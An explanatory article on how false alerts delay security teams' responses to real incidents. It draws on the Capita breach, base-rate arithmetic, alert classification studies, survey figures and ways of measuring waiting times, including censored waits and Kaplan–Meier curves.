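# How False Alerts Delay the Response to Real Incidents, and How to Measure the Delay

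## What automated detectors ask of the people who check their alerts

Automated detectors examine far more events than any staff could. They monitor card payments for banks, patients in hospitals, posts and messages on online platforms, and the computer networks of most large organisations. When an event matches a rule or looks unusual, the detector sends staff an alert, a message that something needs checking. Alert triage is the first check, in which a person either dismisses the alert or passes it on for investigation. The aim is to find incidents, meaning real attacks, frauds or medical emergencies of the kind the detector exists to catch. Most alerts turn out to be something else, and a real incident may have to wait while staff work through them.

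### One alert in a security operations centre

In computer security, the team that checks alerts is usually the security operations centre (SOC), which monitors an organisation's systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes how this usually works. Detection software on computers and network links raises alerts, and a central system gathers them and adds more by comparing records from different sources. First-tier analysts triage the alerts, second-tier analysts investigate those the first tier escalates, and a third tier does forensic work and searches for hidden threats. A mistake at the first tier is hard to undo because a closed alert may receive no further review, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on automating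 triage.

The *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025), issued by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the timing of one such alert almost to the minute. Capita is an outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees whose services include administering pensions. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached an employee's device. At 08:00 the detection software raised a "high" priority alert, the second of Capita's four levels. The alert identified the device and pointed to a written procedure for the analyst to follow. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, and at about 08:50 the SOC received an automatic message about a missed target.

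At 12:21 the attacker logged on with an administrator account with wide powers over the network. The SOC quarantined the first device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert. By then the attacker had a foothold elsewhere, and over the following week copied nearly a terabyte of data, then locked Capita's staff out of their systems. The ICO fined the company £14 million. In its statement *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), it put the number of people affected at 6.6 million. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have contained the attack.

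Capita objected to the claim that it had gone 58 hours without a response, because its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO answered that the process had already run long enough to fetch two further pieces of malware, and that a person was needed to disconnect the device. They disagreed partly about what counts as a response. A response time means little without a defined end point, which here is the quarantine of the device.

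The SOC had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for an organisation of that size. In every month since November 2022, it had answered fewer than 30% of its high-priority alerts within the hour. High-priority alerts arrived at twice their usual daily rate in March 2023, but the ICO gave this little weight because the SOC had done even worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts to handle. The case is therefore good evidence of the harm that a delayed response can cause. It is weaker evidence about false alerts. To attribute the delay to them, we would need to know what else the analyst on shift was checking during those 58 hours and how much of it was harmless.

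### Four outcomes and the base rate

Any event that a detector examines can end in one of four ways. The detector may flag an incident (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it may flag a harmless event (a false positive) or rightly let it pass (a true negative). Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, of which 10 are attacks:

| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
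| Alert | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| No alert | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of incidents that the detector catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, here 1,000 out of 999,990, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real incidents, here only 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly.

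The reason lies in the base rate, the share of all monitored events that are incidents, which in this example is one in 100,000. Bayes' theorem gives the relationship:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

When incidents are rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. People tend to overlook this when they judge odds by intuition, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument into computer security and introduced it with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick.

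He then imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alerts to be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, the installation would get 100 false alerts a day and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson chose these quantities as reasonable assumptions and said they needed checking against observation. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact values. As long as incidents are rare, the false positive rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than its sensitivity does.

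At five minutes per alert, checking the 1,009 alerts in the table takes about 84 hours a day, more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. The nine real attacks account for 45 minutes of that time. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alerts a day, checking would take about 9 hours, and precision would rise to about 8%. Raising sensitivity to 100% at the original false positive rate would add only one true alert and leave precision at about 1%.

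Five minutes is a fair figure for a quick first check. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes the same pace, 12 alerts per analyst per hour. Five minutes is low for serious alerts, though. In a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigations, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Part of the difficulty may be that little past experience applies, since more than half of the 596 alerts sampled for the paper were of a kind the SOC had not seen before. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the alerts in the table would take 168 to 336 analyst-hours a day.

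Reported precision in the field varies greatly. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, far below the 0.9% in the example. Erbacher quotes a survey by the security company FireEye in which executives at large enterprises put the share of false alerts at 52%. The two figures probably measure different things, since an alert can be correct about what it detected without being linked to a true attack. Differences between organisations could also explain some of the gap.

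Laboratory figures also need care because researchers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than real network traffic. Erbacher mentions one data set in which 40% of the records are attacks. On such data, the detector in the table would reach a precision of 99.8% with its sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged. Buyers who expect that precision on their own networks will hire far too few people to check alerts.

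The estimated workload also depends on what is counted as an event. Axelsson grouped ten log records into one event, whereas Erbacher counted every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. For a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, with 0.37% of packets wrongly flagged, Erbacher calculated about 443,000 false alerts an hour and a need for nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. He meant the staffing figure as a criticism of researchers who call such error rates low, not as a realistic way to staff a SOC. Workload can't be estimated from a false positive rate without the number of events per day.

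### What "false alarm rate" means

Much of the literature uses "false alarm rate", but with different meanings. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it as the probability that the detector flags a harmless event, which is the false positive rate. Layman and Roden (2023) define it as "the ratio of false alarms to all alarms" in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. For the detector in the table, the rate is 0.1% under the first definition and 99.1% under the second. Axelsson formally adopts the first, but in the same article he writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which makes sense only under the second.

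Erbacher collected further definitions of the phrase from published work. Some researchers use it for the share of attacks that the detector misses, which involves no alarm at all, and others for the sum or average of two error rates. He also found a review that compared results directly even though they came from different formulas. He advises dropping the term. Weather forecasters have had similar trouble, judging by a 2009 corrigendum in the journal *Weather and Forecasting* entitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

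Even the term "false positive rate" can be misleading. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious. This definition measures the analyst's errors and excludes harmless events that never caused an alert.

From here on, "false positive rate" means only the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. We use "the share of alerts that are false" for the other measure, which equals 100% minus precision. Figures that a study reports as a "false alarm rate" have to be converted to one of these two measures before they are compared.

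### How false alerts hold up a real one

The simplest mechanism is a queue. Ten analysts working eight hours each can do 80 hours of checking a day, but the detector in the example creates 84 hours of work. The backlog therefore grows by four hours every day, even if every analyst works at full speed and makes no mistakes. A larger team would still have queues because alerts arrive in bursts. Queueing formulas can estimate how long a real alert waits. Assigning priority levels helps only if the levels are correct. The ICO thought Capita's alert should have gone up to the highest level once the software had identified the malware. Measuring this delay requires recording the time from an alert's arrival to when someone opens it, along with how many alerts arrive and how long each one takes to check.

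False alerts may also change how people work. Axelsson expected that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore alerts, even when there were few enough to check them all. He cited old advice from physical security that intruders should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. In 2000 he knew of no experiments on this in computer security, and he relied on studies of people running power stations, mills and ships. Layman and Roden have since tested it with 52 volunteers, who worked more slowly when more of the alerts were false but showed no significant loss of sensitivity. Detecting such a change in a real team requires timing each check, from opening the alert to reaching a decision, and scoring the decisions against the truth. The alerts being compared must be similar, since a check may be slow only because the case is hard. Ndichu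 and colleagues propose one measure of this kind, the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later hour.

Analysts never look at some alerts. Under pressure, they skim by severity or write blanket suppression rules, which stop a detector from raising alerts in stated circumstances. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the breach at the American retailer Target as a case of warnings lost in noise. Teams can measure this problem with the uninvestigated rate, Ndichu and colleagues' term for the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision. It should be reported separately because unopened alerts have no response time and so are left out of the average. A team that stops opening half its alerts may well see its average response time improve. Suppressed alerts are even harder to count because they may leave no entry in the queue.

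Ndichu and colleagues apply the term "alert fatigue" when any one of three quantities passes a limit set by the site: the uninvestigated rate, the loss of accuracy, or their version of the false positive rate. This definition is useful as a warning, but it combines problems that need different remedies. Adding analysts will shorten a queue but may not help analysts who no longer trust the detector. The term is more useful in its narrower sense of slower or less careful responses that someone attributes to repeated exposure to alerts needing no action.

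Any of these could explain Capita's 58 hours. The alert may have sat in a long queue, an analyst may have opened it early and thought it minor, or nobody may have looked at it until something else happened. Capita told the ICO that its staff escalated the alert on 24 March because the software had detected the theft of stored passwords. That sounds more like a new warning drawing attention to the device than the original alert reaching the front of a queue, but only a record of when someone first opened the alert could show which happened.

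## Deciding which alerts count as false

Even a full record of what Capita's analyst checked during those 58 hours would not be enough to calculate the time lost to false alerts without first deciding what "false" means. The earlier example divided all events into attacks and harmless events, but many real alerts fit neither description well. A stranger may try thousands of passwords on a server without getting in. A company's own security team may scan its network for weak points, which looks much like an attacker doing the same. If a SOC counts both as false, its analysts seem to waste nearly all their time, far more than if it counted both as true, even though they do the same work. A manager could halve the reported time lost to false alerts by changing how one category is counted, without shortening the wait for real alerts.

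### Four kinds of alert

| Kind of alert | Example | Did the event the detector looks for take place? | Was anyone hostile involved? | What would save checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector error | Software mistakes an ordinary file for malware | No | No | Correcting the rule |
| Benign trigger | The company scans its own network | Yes | No | Recording the scan as an exception |
| Failed attempt | A stranger guesses passwords without success | Yes | Yes | Blocking the source automatically |
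| Incident | An intruder logs in and copies data | Yes | Yes | Nothing, since someone has to respond |

Detector errors and benign triggers can be hard to tell apart. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed a security manager whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it into websites. Every sale set off an alert. These alerts could count as benign triggers, because the rule matched the words it was written to find, or as detector errors, because nobody had sent a database command. A written definition has to specify whether reviewers should judge an alert by the rule's wording or by its purpose. Purpose is the better choice, because reviewers who judge by wording will never count a badly written rule's alerts as errors.

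Hospital researchers call a bedside monitor's alert valid if it reports the patient's condition correctly, and actionable if it is valid and someone needs to act on it. A loose sensor produces an invalid alert. When a child cries, the heart rate may really go above the limit, so the alert is valid, but it isn't actionable because the rate will settle without treatment. The children's hospital studies in a later section depend on this distinction. In security, a benign trigger is usually valid but not actionable. A failed attempt, such as a blocked password guess, may need no further response, but it is actionable if it reveals an exposed server that someone needs to close off.

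Actionability is the more useful of the two for measuring delay, because any alert that needs no action takes time away from those that do. An alert is actionable if it needed action, whether or not staff took any. If "actionable" just meant that someone acted, the alert for an incident that everyone ignored would count as non-actionable, and the figures would leave out the mistake. Capita's alert needed action from the morning it arrived, although the device stayed connected for more than two days.

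### One SOC's alerts under different definitions

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre's SOC has nine members and serves more than 17,000 users. Parts of the centre's network are open to researchers elsewhere, which makes hostile connections hard to tell from legitimate ones. All the alerts came from Zeek, a network monitoring tool, so the total excludes alerts from software on individual computers.

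The abstract gives a range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were associated with true attacks, 27% with failed attempts and 49% with benign triggers. These numbers do not all describe the same period. The SOC received an average of about 134,700 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. The researchers classified only the alerts from the later period:

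| Class | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks (successful) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The table has no row for detector errors. Any that occurred are among the unknown alerts, along with unrecognised attempts and benign triggers and perhaps some attacks that the SOC missed. The share of alerts that are false therefore depends on the definition and on what the unknown alerts really were:

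| What "false" means | If no unknown alerts were false | If all unknown alerts were false |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misread the event | 0% | 23.7% |
| Nobody hostile was involved | 48.9% | 72.6% |
| No attack succeeded | 76.3% | 99.99% |

Under the last definition, the lower figure would be correct only if 3.4 million alerts came from successful attacks that nobody discovered, so the true figure is surely close to 99.99%. The other two ranges are harder to narrow.

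A class's share of alerts can differ from its share of analysts' time, even when the class is well defined. From 2020 the SOC had a system that automatically blocked some hostile addresses, and it handled 44.9% of the later alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. Without the blocked alerts, the queue was about 57% benign triggers, 43% unknown and 0.014% true attacks. It contained no known failed attempts, because the researchers used the automatic blocks to identify them. Failed attempts therefore made up more than a quarter of all alerts but took up almost no triage time.

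At five minutes each, the remaining alerts would take about 1,150 hours a day to check. If all nine members of the SOC did nothing else for eight hours, they could check about 860, or 6% of them. They must have dealt with most of the rest in bulk or left them unopened. Multiplying the number of false alerts by five minutes would therefore overstate the time the SOC spent on them.

The count of true attacks has a different weakness, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from a single break-in in November 2021. An intruder got into a database through an account with no password and used the server to attack other machines. Without that intruder, there would have been 13 true alerts in 20 months, or about one in 1.1 million alerts. Reports of precision should therefore include the number of separate incidents as well as the number of alerts.

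In that break-in, the first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst cut off the server at 07:11. The 17,839 alerts the SOC received that day may not explain the whole delay. Thin staffing overnight is at least as good an explanation, since this SOC discovered most of its attacks during working hours, when more people were available.

About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the network on five different days and set off five alerts. A definition that counts these failed attempts as false alerts discards an early warning, but nobody could have picked out those five by eye from nearly four million similar ones. The definition has to suit the purpose, because failed attempts matter for predicting attacks but most of them don't need an analyst's immediate attention.

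### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99% figure in the paper's title comes from an interview with one lead analyst rather than a count of alarms. The analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that staff still had to look at them.

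The researchers concluded that most of that 99% were benign triggers. Another interviewee, an incident responder, described alerts set off by legitimate activity that matched their conditions perfectly, and thought such alerts were very common. This may explain why earlier interviews with 18 SOC staff found little concern about false positives. People who use the term only for detector errors can truthfully report few, even if colleagues who use it for any alert that leads nowhere complain about them often.

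Whether an alert counts as false also depends on who is judging it. Some of the SOCs monitored other companies' networks for a fee, and one engineer said that most analysts there were afraid not to report an alert to the customer. A customer who already knew about the activity might call the alert a false positive, while the SOC could count it as a success.

The interviews are good evidence that analysts use the term in different ways, but they can't show how common each kind of alert is, partly because the researchers recruited participants through senior managers rather than at random. The few numbers survey respondents offered varied widely. One said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

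### How reliable analysts' own labels are

Analysts often mark an alert as true or false when they close it, but these marks may not be reliable. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how far such judgements can be trusted. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from the SOC's own past alerts. The analysts worked alone with their usual tools for up to 30 minutes, deciding whether each alert was true or false and writing down why. The researchers labelled four of the cases false and two true.

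The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, though calling every case false would have scored 67%. They gave a reason for 57 of the correct decisions, and the researchers accepted 22 of those reasons, or 39%, although the case-by-case results add up to 23. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled scan of the network as harmless, and eight explained it properly. Eleven correctly dismissed some traffic from software developers, but only one could say that it was harmless because a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some analysts said they had relied on what felt normal.

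In the two true cases, security software had blocked a connection to an attacker's server and quarantined a malicious script. Analysts wrongly dismissed these alerts in four of 24 decisions and skipped one. One of the weaker explanations was "action was prevented, it is OK". That is a sensible reason not to act, but the analysts were asked whether the alert was true.

The researchers had trouble with labels too, and classified one of their six cases in two ways. In their summary, they list the case, which involved a routine Windows connection test, as a false positive. In a footnote, they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine analysts who received credit were wrong, three who did not were right, and the overall score falls from 83% to 75%.

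The low score for explanations may exaggerate the problem. Most participants said they had too little time, and they could not consult colleagues as they normally would. The researchers accept that some may have understood a case but explained it poorly. The study also covers only one SOC. Still, when an alert is closed as "false" with no usable reason, an engineer cannot tell from the record whether to correct the rule or record an exception.

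### A labelling procedure

Reviewers should agree on written definitions before they look at any alerts. Asking them several questions about each alert is safer than asking for one verdict. Did the event that the rule is meant to detect take place? Was anyone hostile behind it, and did they succeed? Did someone need to act, given what the SOC could have known at the time? Reviewers must be able to answer "unknown", or they will guess and readers will mistake the guesses for findings.

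The definitions also need to cover what counts as one alert. Zeek combines a scan of many addresses into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues separated these by target, their 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. A choice like this can change every percentage in a study.

Two people should then label the same random sample independently, without seeing the original analyst's decision or how long the alert waited. Otherwise a reviewer may assume that an alert left for two days can't have been important. At least one reviewer has to know the organisation well. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up but not documented.

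Agreement needs measuring before the reviewers discuss their differences. The three people who graded the explanations for Moosmann and colleagues agreed on 82% of them at that stage. Simple percentages can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

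Suppose two reviewers label 200 alerts and each marks 10 as needing action, but they have only five of those in common. They agree on those five and on 185 that needed no action, which is 95% agreement. Two people who each picked 10 alerts at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, well short of the maximum of 1. The reviewers disagree almost entirely about the alerts that matter most, so they should rewrite the definition and label a fresh sample before going on.

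Software can extend hand labelling to a larger set if someone checks its errors. For *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) wrote a program to find changes that narrow detection rules and compared its results with blinded hand labels. About 83% of the changes it flagged did narrow a rule, and it found 91% of all the changes that did. A SOC that labels alerts with software should publish the same two figures.

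Finally, reviewers should recheck a sample of the alerts that analysts dismissed, since an incident closed by mistake otherwise counts as a false alert. A small random sample can reveal confusion between common classes, but it will rarely include a missed incident. If 300 dismissed alerts contain no incident, incidents could still make up about 1% of all dismissed alerts. This follows from the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit is three divided by the sample size. In the supercomputing centre's queue, 1% would be nearly 140 alerts a day. Only about one in 7,100 alerts in that queue was true, so a sample of 300 would usually contain no true alerts even if the analysts had missed every one.

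A second, targeted sample is more likely to find analysts' mistakes. It can include alerts about machines that later proved to be compromised, and unusual combinations of alerts on one machine, which appeared in all three of the successful attacks that the researchers could compare with other alerts. Its results should be kept separate from the random sample's, because they would exaggerate how often analysts make mistakes. Rechecking alerts also can't find incidents that raised no alert. Four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners or other sources.

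### Checking the survey figures

Few organisations publish labelled alerts, so articles about false alerts tend to quote industry surveys. One of the most common figures comes from the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), a report for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Rapid7's *Alert Fatigue to Action* cites it as showing that "73% of organizations now list false positives as their top detection challenge". Stamus Networks describes the result similarly. Both companies sponsored the survey and sell security products.

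The survey asked respondents to select all the "main challenges" they faced in detecting threats. False positives were the most common choice, at 73%, followed by the volume of data at 60% and a lack of skilled staff at 59%. Because the survey did not ask for a top challenge, the 73% may include respondents who considered staffing by far the worst problem.

It would be a bigger mistake to read the figure as the share of alerts that are false. A separate question asked how frequently respondents encountered false positives:

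| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very frequently (over 80%) | 20% |
| Frequently (41–80%) | 42% |
| Occasionally (15–40%) | 30% |
| Rarely (under 15%) | 8% |
| Never | 1% |

The question did not specify what the percentages were percentages of. If they mean shares of alerts, the average across respondents is at most about 67%, even if every respondent is at the top of their band. Using the middle of each band gives about 52%. Neither figure is an estimate for alerts in general, because a SOC with 100 alerts a day counts as much as one with 100,000.

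Lemon does not define a false positive, so respondents could decide for themselves whether to count benign triggers and failed attempts. Only 43% said their organisation used the false positive rate to measure performance, which suggests that many of the others answered from impression. The 73% was up from 64% a year earlier, but the counts in the report imply only about 300 respondents, compared with almost 400 in the SANS (2024) survey. If both samples were random, the nine-point rise would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They were not random, and some or all of the rise could have come from a change in who chose to answer.

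Figures can lose their context in academic papers too. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran write that "analysts themselves describe false-positive rates approaching 99 per cent", but only one analyst said this, and they leave out the finding that most of those alerts were benign triggers. They also apply the supercomputing centre's 0.01% and 49% to the full range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although nobody classified the alerts from the busier years.

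## Recording how long real incidents wait

Once reviewers have agreed which alerts were real, a team can work out how long those alerts waited. It needs five times for each one: when the event happened, when the detector raised the alert, when someone first opened it, when that person reached a verdict, and when staff contained the threat. For Capita's alert, the ICO established three of the five:

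| Interval | From | To | Capita's alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Event | Alert | 8 minutes |
| Wait | Alert | First opened | Not known |
| Checking time | First opened | Verdict | Not known |
| Time to act | Verdict | Containment | Not known |
| Whole response | Alert | Containment | 58 hours 7 minutes |

A team that records only the whole response can't tell a long queue from slow checking.

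Each recorded time needs a written definition, including the start time. Capita's security software detected the theft of stored passwords at 13:06 on 23 March. Measuring from that detection makes the response time 29 hours instead of 58. Fluency Security's *Run Your SOC like an MSSP* notes that a case may contain many alerts, and someone has to choose which one to measure from. Delay should be measured from the first alert that belonged to the incident. Otherwise, a team that ignores three alerts and answers the fourth will appear to have responded quickly.

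The end point is just as hard to define. Capita took the device out of quarantine on 28 March, after a clean virus scan. That day its staff noticed suspicious activity on three devices, and the next day the attacker began copying data. The 58 hours were therefore the time Capita took to isolate one device, and the attack continued afterwards.

### Collecting the times

A SOC's software already records most of these times. *Performance SOC metrics, part 1*, by Expel, which runs a SOC for its customers, describes how to extract when each alert arrived, when an analyst started looking at it and when the analyst closed it. Expel advises teams to decide what they want to measure before settling for whatever data they have.

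*Monitoring and Improving Managed Security Services inside a Security Operation Center* (Khalili, 2015) supports this advice. Over 57 days, Khalili recorded the mouse clicks of six analysts who served 40 customers of a commercial SOC. The logs showed how long analysts spent on each step of a check, but not when the alerts had arrived. To simulate waiting times, Khalili asked the SOC's experts for an average and generated random waits around their answer of two hours. The SOC also promised its customers a two-hour response time, so the experts may have been quoting a target. The simulated waits are therefore not evidence of how long alerts really waited, though the logs are useful evidence of how long checks took.

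Click records also contain errors. Khalili's software ended each action when the next one began, so if an analyst left the desk, the absence counted as work. Khalili treated any step longer than 30 minutes as an error and adjusted it. This adjustment removes lunch breaks, but it would also shorten a step that really took 45 minutes, and such steps are most likely in difficult incidents.

Teams should also record whether a person or a program opened the alert. Dropzone AI's *Metrics Guide* counts an alert as acknowledged when "someone (or something)" starts looking into it. If a program opens every alert within a second, the time to acknowledgement falls almost to zero, even if a person doesn't look at the alert until the next day.

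### What "mean time to detect" and "mean time to respond" leave open

Suppose an intruder gets into a server at 09:00, leaving a suspicious log entry, and the detector raises an alert at 09:02. An analyst opens the alert at 09:40, creates an incident case at 09:55 and disconnects the server at 10:30. The detection time could be 2, 40 or 55 minutes, depending on whether the incident counts as detected when the detector raises the alert, when the analyst opens it or when the analyst creates the case.

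| Source | Time to detect runs from | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Suspicious log entry | Alert | 2 minutes |
| Contrast Security | Alert | Analyst opens it | 38 minutes |
| WatchGuard | First sign of the attack | Incident case created | 55 minutes |

All three companies sell security products. The definition in Datadog's *Security operational metrics* measures only the time the software takes, and Datadog has a separate "time to acknowledge" for the wait. The definition in Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* measures only the wait, while WatchGuard's combines detection, waiting and checking. Contrast Security also publishes a benchmark with three levels, the best of which is under 15 minutes. A SOC that compared its two minutes from Datadog's software with that benchmark would put itself in the top level, although its analyst took 38 minutes to open the alert.

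"Mean time to respond" is also ambiguous. Fluency Security uses it to mean how quickly a response begins, while Rapid7 uses it to mean how quickly the team remediates or resolves the problem. AirMDR's *Deciphering Security Incident Metrics* lists seven words that the R in the abbreviation MTTR may represent, including "repair", "recovery" and "review", and notes that the industry has no standard.

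Red Canary's *Cybersecurity metrics* concludes that nobody can make sense of published times without seeing how they were calculated. The same caution applies to response targets. The ICO found Capita's one-hour target for high-priority alerts reasonable after comparing it with those of 16 other services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.13 hours. The comparison depends on all 17 organisations meaning the same thing by "respond", and Capita and the ICO did not agree on what it meant even for a single alert.

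The safest course is to drop both names and give the two end points each time, as in "from alert to first opened".

### An hourly average for the whole queue

Even with clear end points, an average depends on which alerts go into it. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, use a measure that they first proposed in 2018, the total time for alert investigation (TTA):

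TTA = time waiting in the queue + time under investigation

Every hour, the SOC averages the TTA of all the alerts its analysts investigated in that hour. Managers set a baseline from periods of normal operation and an upper limit, and a coloured display shows the current average against both. The average rises when alerts surge, when analysts are absent, or when a newly discovered weakness makes each check take longer. In their simulations, Shah and colleagues used this average to decide when an overloaded SOC should pass alerts to another site.

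Counting every alert makes sense for that purpose, because false alerts take up analysts' time just as real ones do. But the average TTA across all alerts can be a badly misleading measure of how long real incidents wait. Suppose analysts investigate 60 alerts in an hour. Fifty-nine are false and have a TTA of 10 minutes each, while the only real one has a TTA of four hours. The average is under 14 minutes. If the real alert had also had a TTA of 10 minutes, the average would have been 10 minutes, and a manager could easily attribute the difference to chance.

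The average also reacts late, since it excludes an alert until someone investigates it. If Capita's analyst did not investigate the alert until shortly before the quarantine, the average would have excluded it for more than two days. A team that always takes the newest alert first could stay at its baseline indefinitely while older alerts waited. Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their simulations by tracking the number of alerts in the backlog, including unopened ones. But that count does not show how old the alerts are or whether any of them are real.

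### Incidents that nobody opened

Leaving out unopened alerts distorts the measured wait most when some of them are real. For example, ten incidents might each raise an alert that the team tracks for eight hours. Analysts open seven of the alerts, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 minutes, and never open the other three.

The mean wait for the seven opened alerts is about 26 minutes, but this leaves out the three that no one opened. Each of those waited at least eight hours. Statisticians call these waits censored because only their minimum length is known. Entering eight hours for each of the three gives a mean of 162 minutes for all ten, and the true mean must be higher.

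Censoring affects percentiles much less than means, because percentiles depend on the order of the waits. When the ten waits are sorted, the fifth is 30 minutes and the sixth is 40, so the median is 35 minutes. It would be the same whether the three unopened alerts had waited nine hours or nine weeks. The 90th percentile, the time within which analysts opened 90% of the alerts, is more than eight hours, which is less precise than "26 minutes" but much more informative.

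Response targets are often percentiles of waiting time. Capita aimed to answer 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, which is the same as aiming for a 95th-percentile wait of at most one hour. In March 2023 its SOC answered 24.76% within an hour, so one hour was roughly the 25th percentile. Percentages like these remain correct when some alerts are unopened, as long as those alerts are counted in the total.

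Ten incidents are too few to estimate the median wait precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the median, based only on the order of the waits, runs from 10 minutes to more than eight hours. But many teams will have no more than ten incidents. At the supercomputing centre, only seven successful attacks in more than four years set off a relevant network alert. Such a team can also record the waits for other actionable alerts, but should report them separately.

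### Reading a Kaplan–Meier curve

So far every alert has had the full eight hours in which someone could open it. Real data are less tidy, since some alerts arrive shortly before the records end. A Kaplan–Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described in 1958 and medical researchers use for survival times, makes use of these alerts for as long as the team could observe them. It starts at 100% and falls each time someone opens an alert:

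share still unopened = previous share × (1 − alerts opened ÷ alerts still waiting just before)

Suppose one of the three unopened alerts arrived only 25 minutes before the records end. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Minutes after the alert | Still waiting just before | Opened | Share still unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
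| 30 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 24% |

The number waiting drops from seven to five between the 20th and 30th minutes, because an analyst opened one alert and the records for another ended. The late arrival therefore counts only in the first four rows. The curve passes 50% at 30 minutes, the estimated median, and stays at 24% from one hour to eight hours.

Both shortcuts give a different answer. Discarding the alert that arrived late leaves two unopened alerts out of nine, or 22%, but ignores that the discarded alert waited at least 25 minutes. Counting it as never opened gives 30%, although an analyst might have opened it a few minutes later.

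The method assumes that alerts whose records end early would have had the same chance of being opened as the others still waiting. That is reasonable when the records end on an arbitrary date, but wrong when software deletes alerts from the queue. If the late arrival had been deleted after 25 minutes, nobody could have opened it later, and 30% would be the correct figure. Deleted alerts have to stay in the calculation as unopened, or the curve will make a team that discards its backlog look faster than it is.

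### Alerts without a verdict

The uninvestigated rate of Ndichu and colleagues, the share of alerts without a decision, describes the same failure across the whole queue. It differs slightly from the share of alerts that nobody opened, because an analyst may open an alert, get called away and never return to it. The rate needs a time limit. Without one, an alert that arrived a minute ago counts the same as one that has waited since last week, and the rate will depend on what time someone runs the report. "No decision within eight hours of arrival" is a workable rule, provided the team counts only alerts that arrived at least eight hours before the report.

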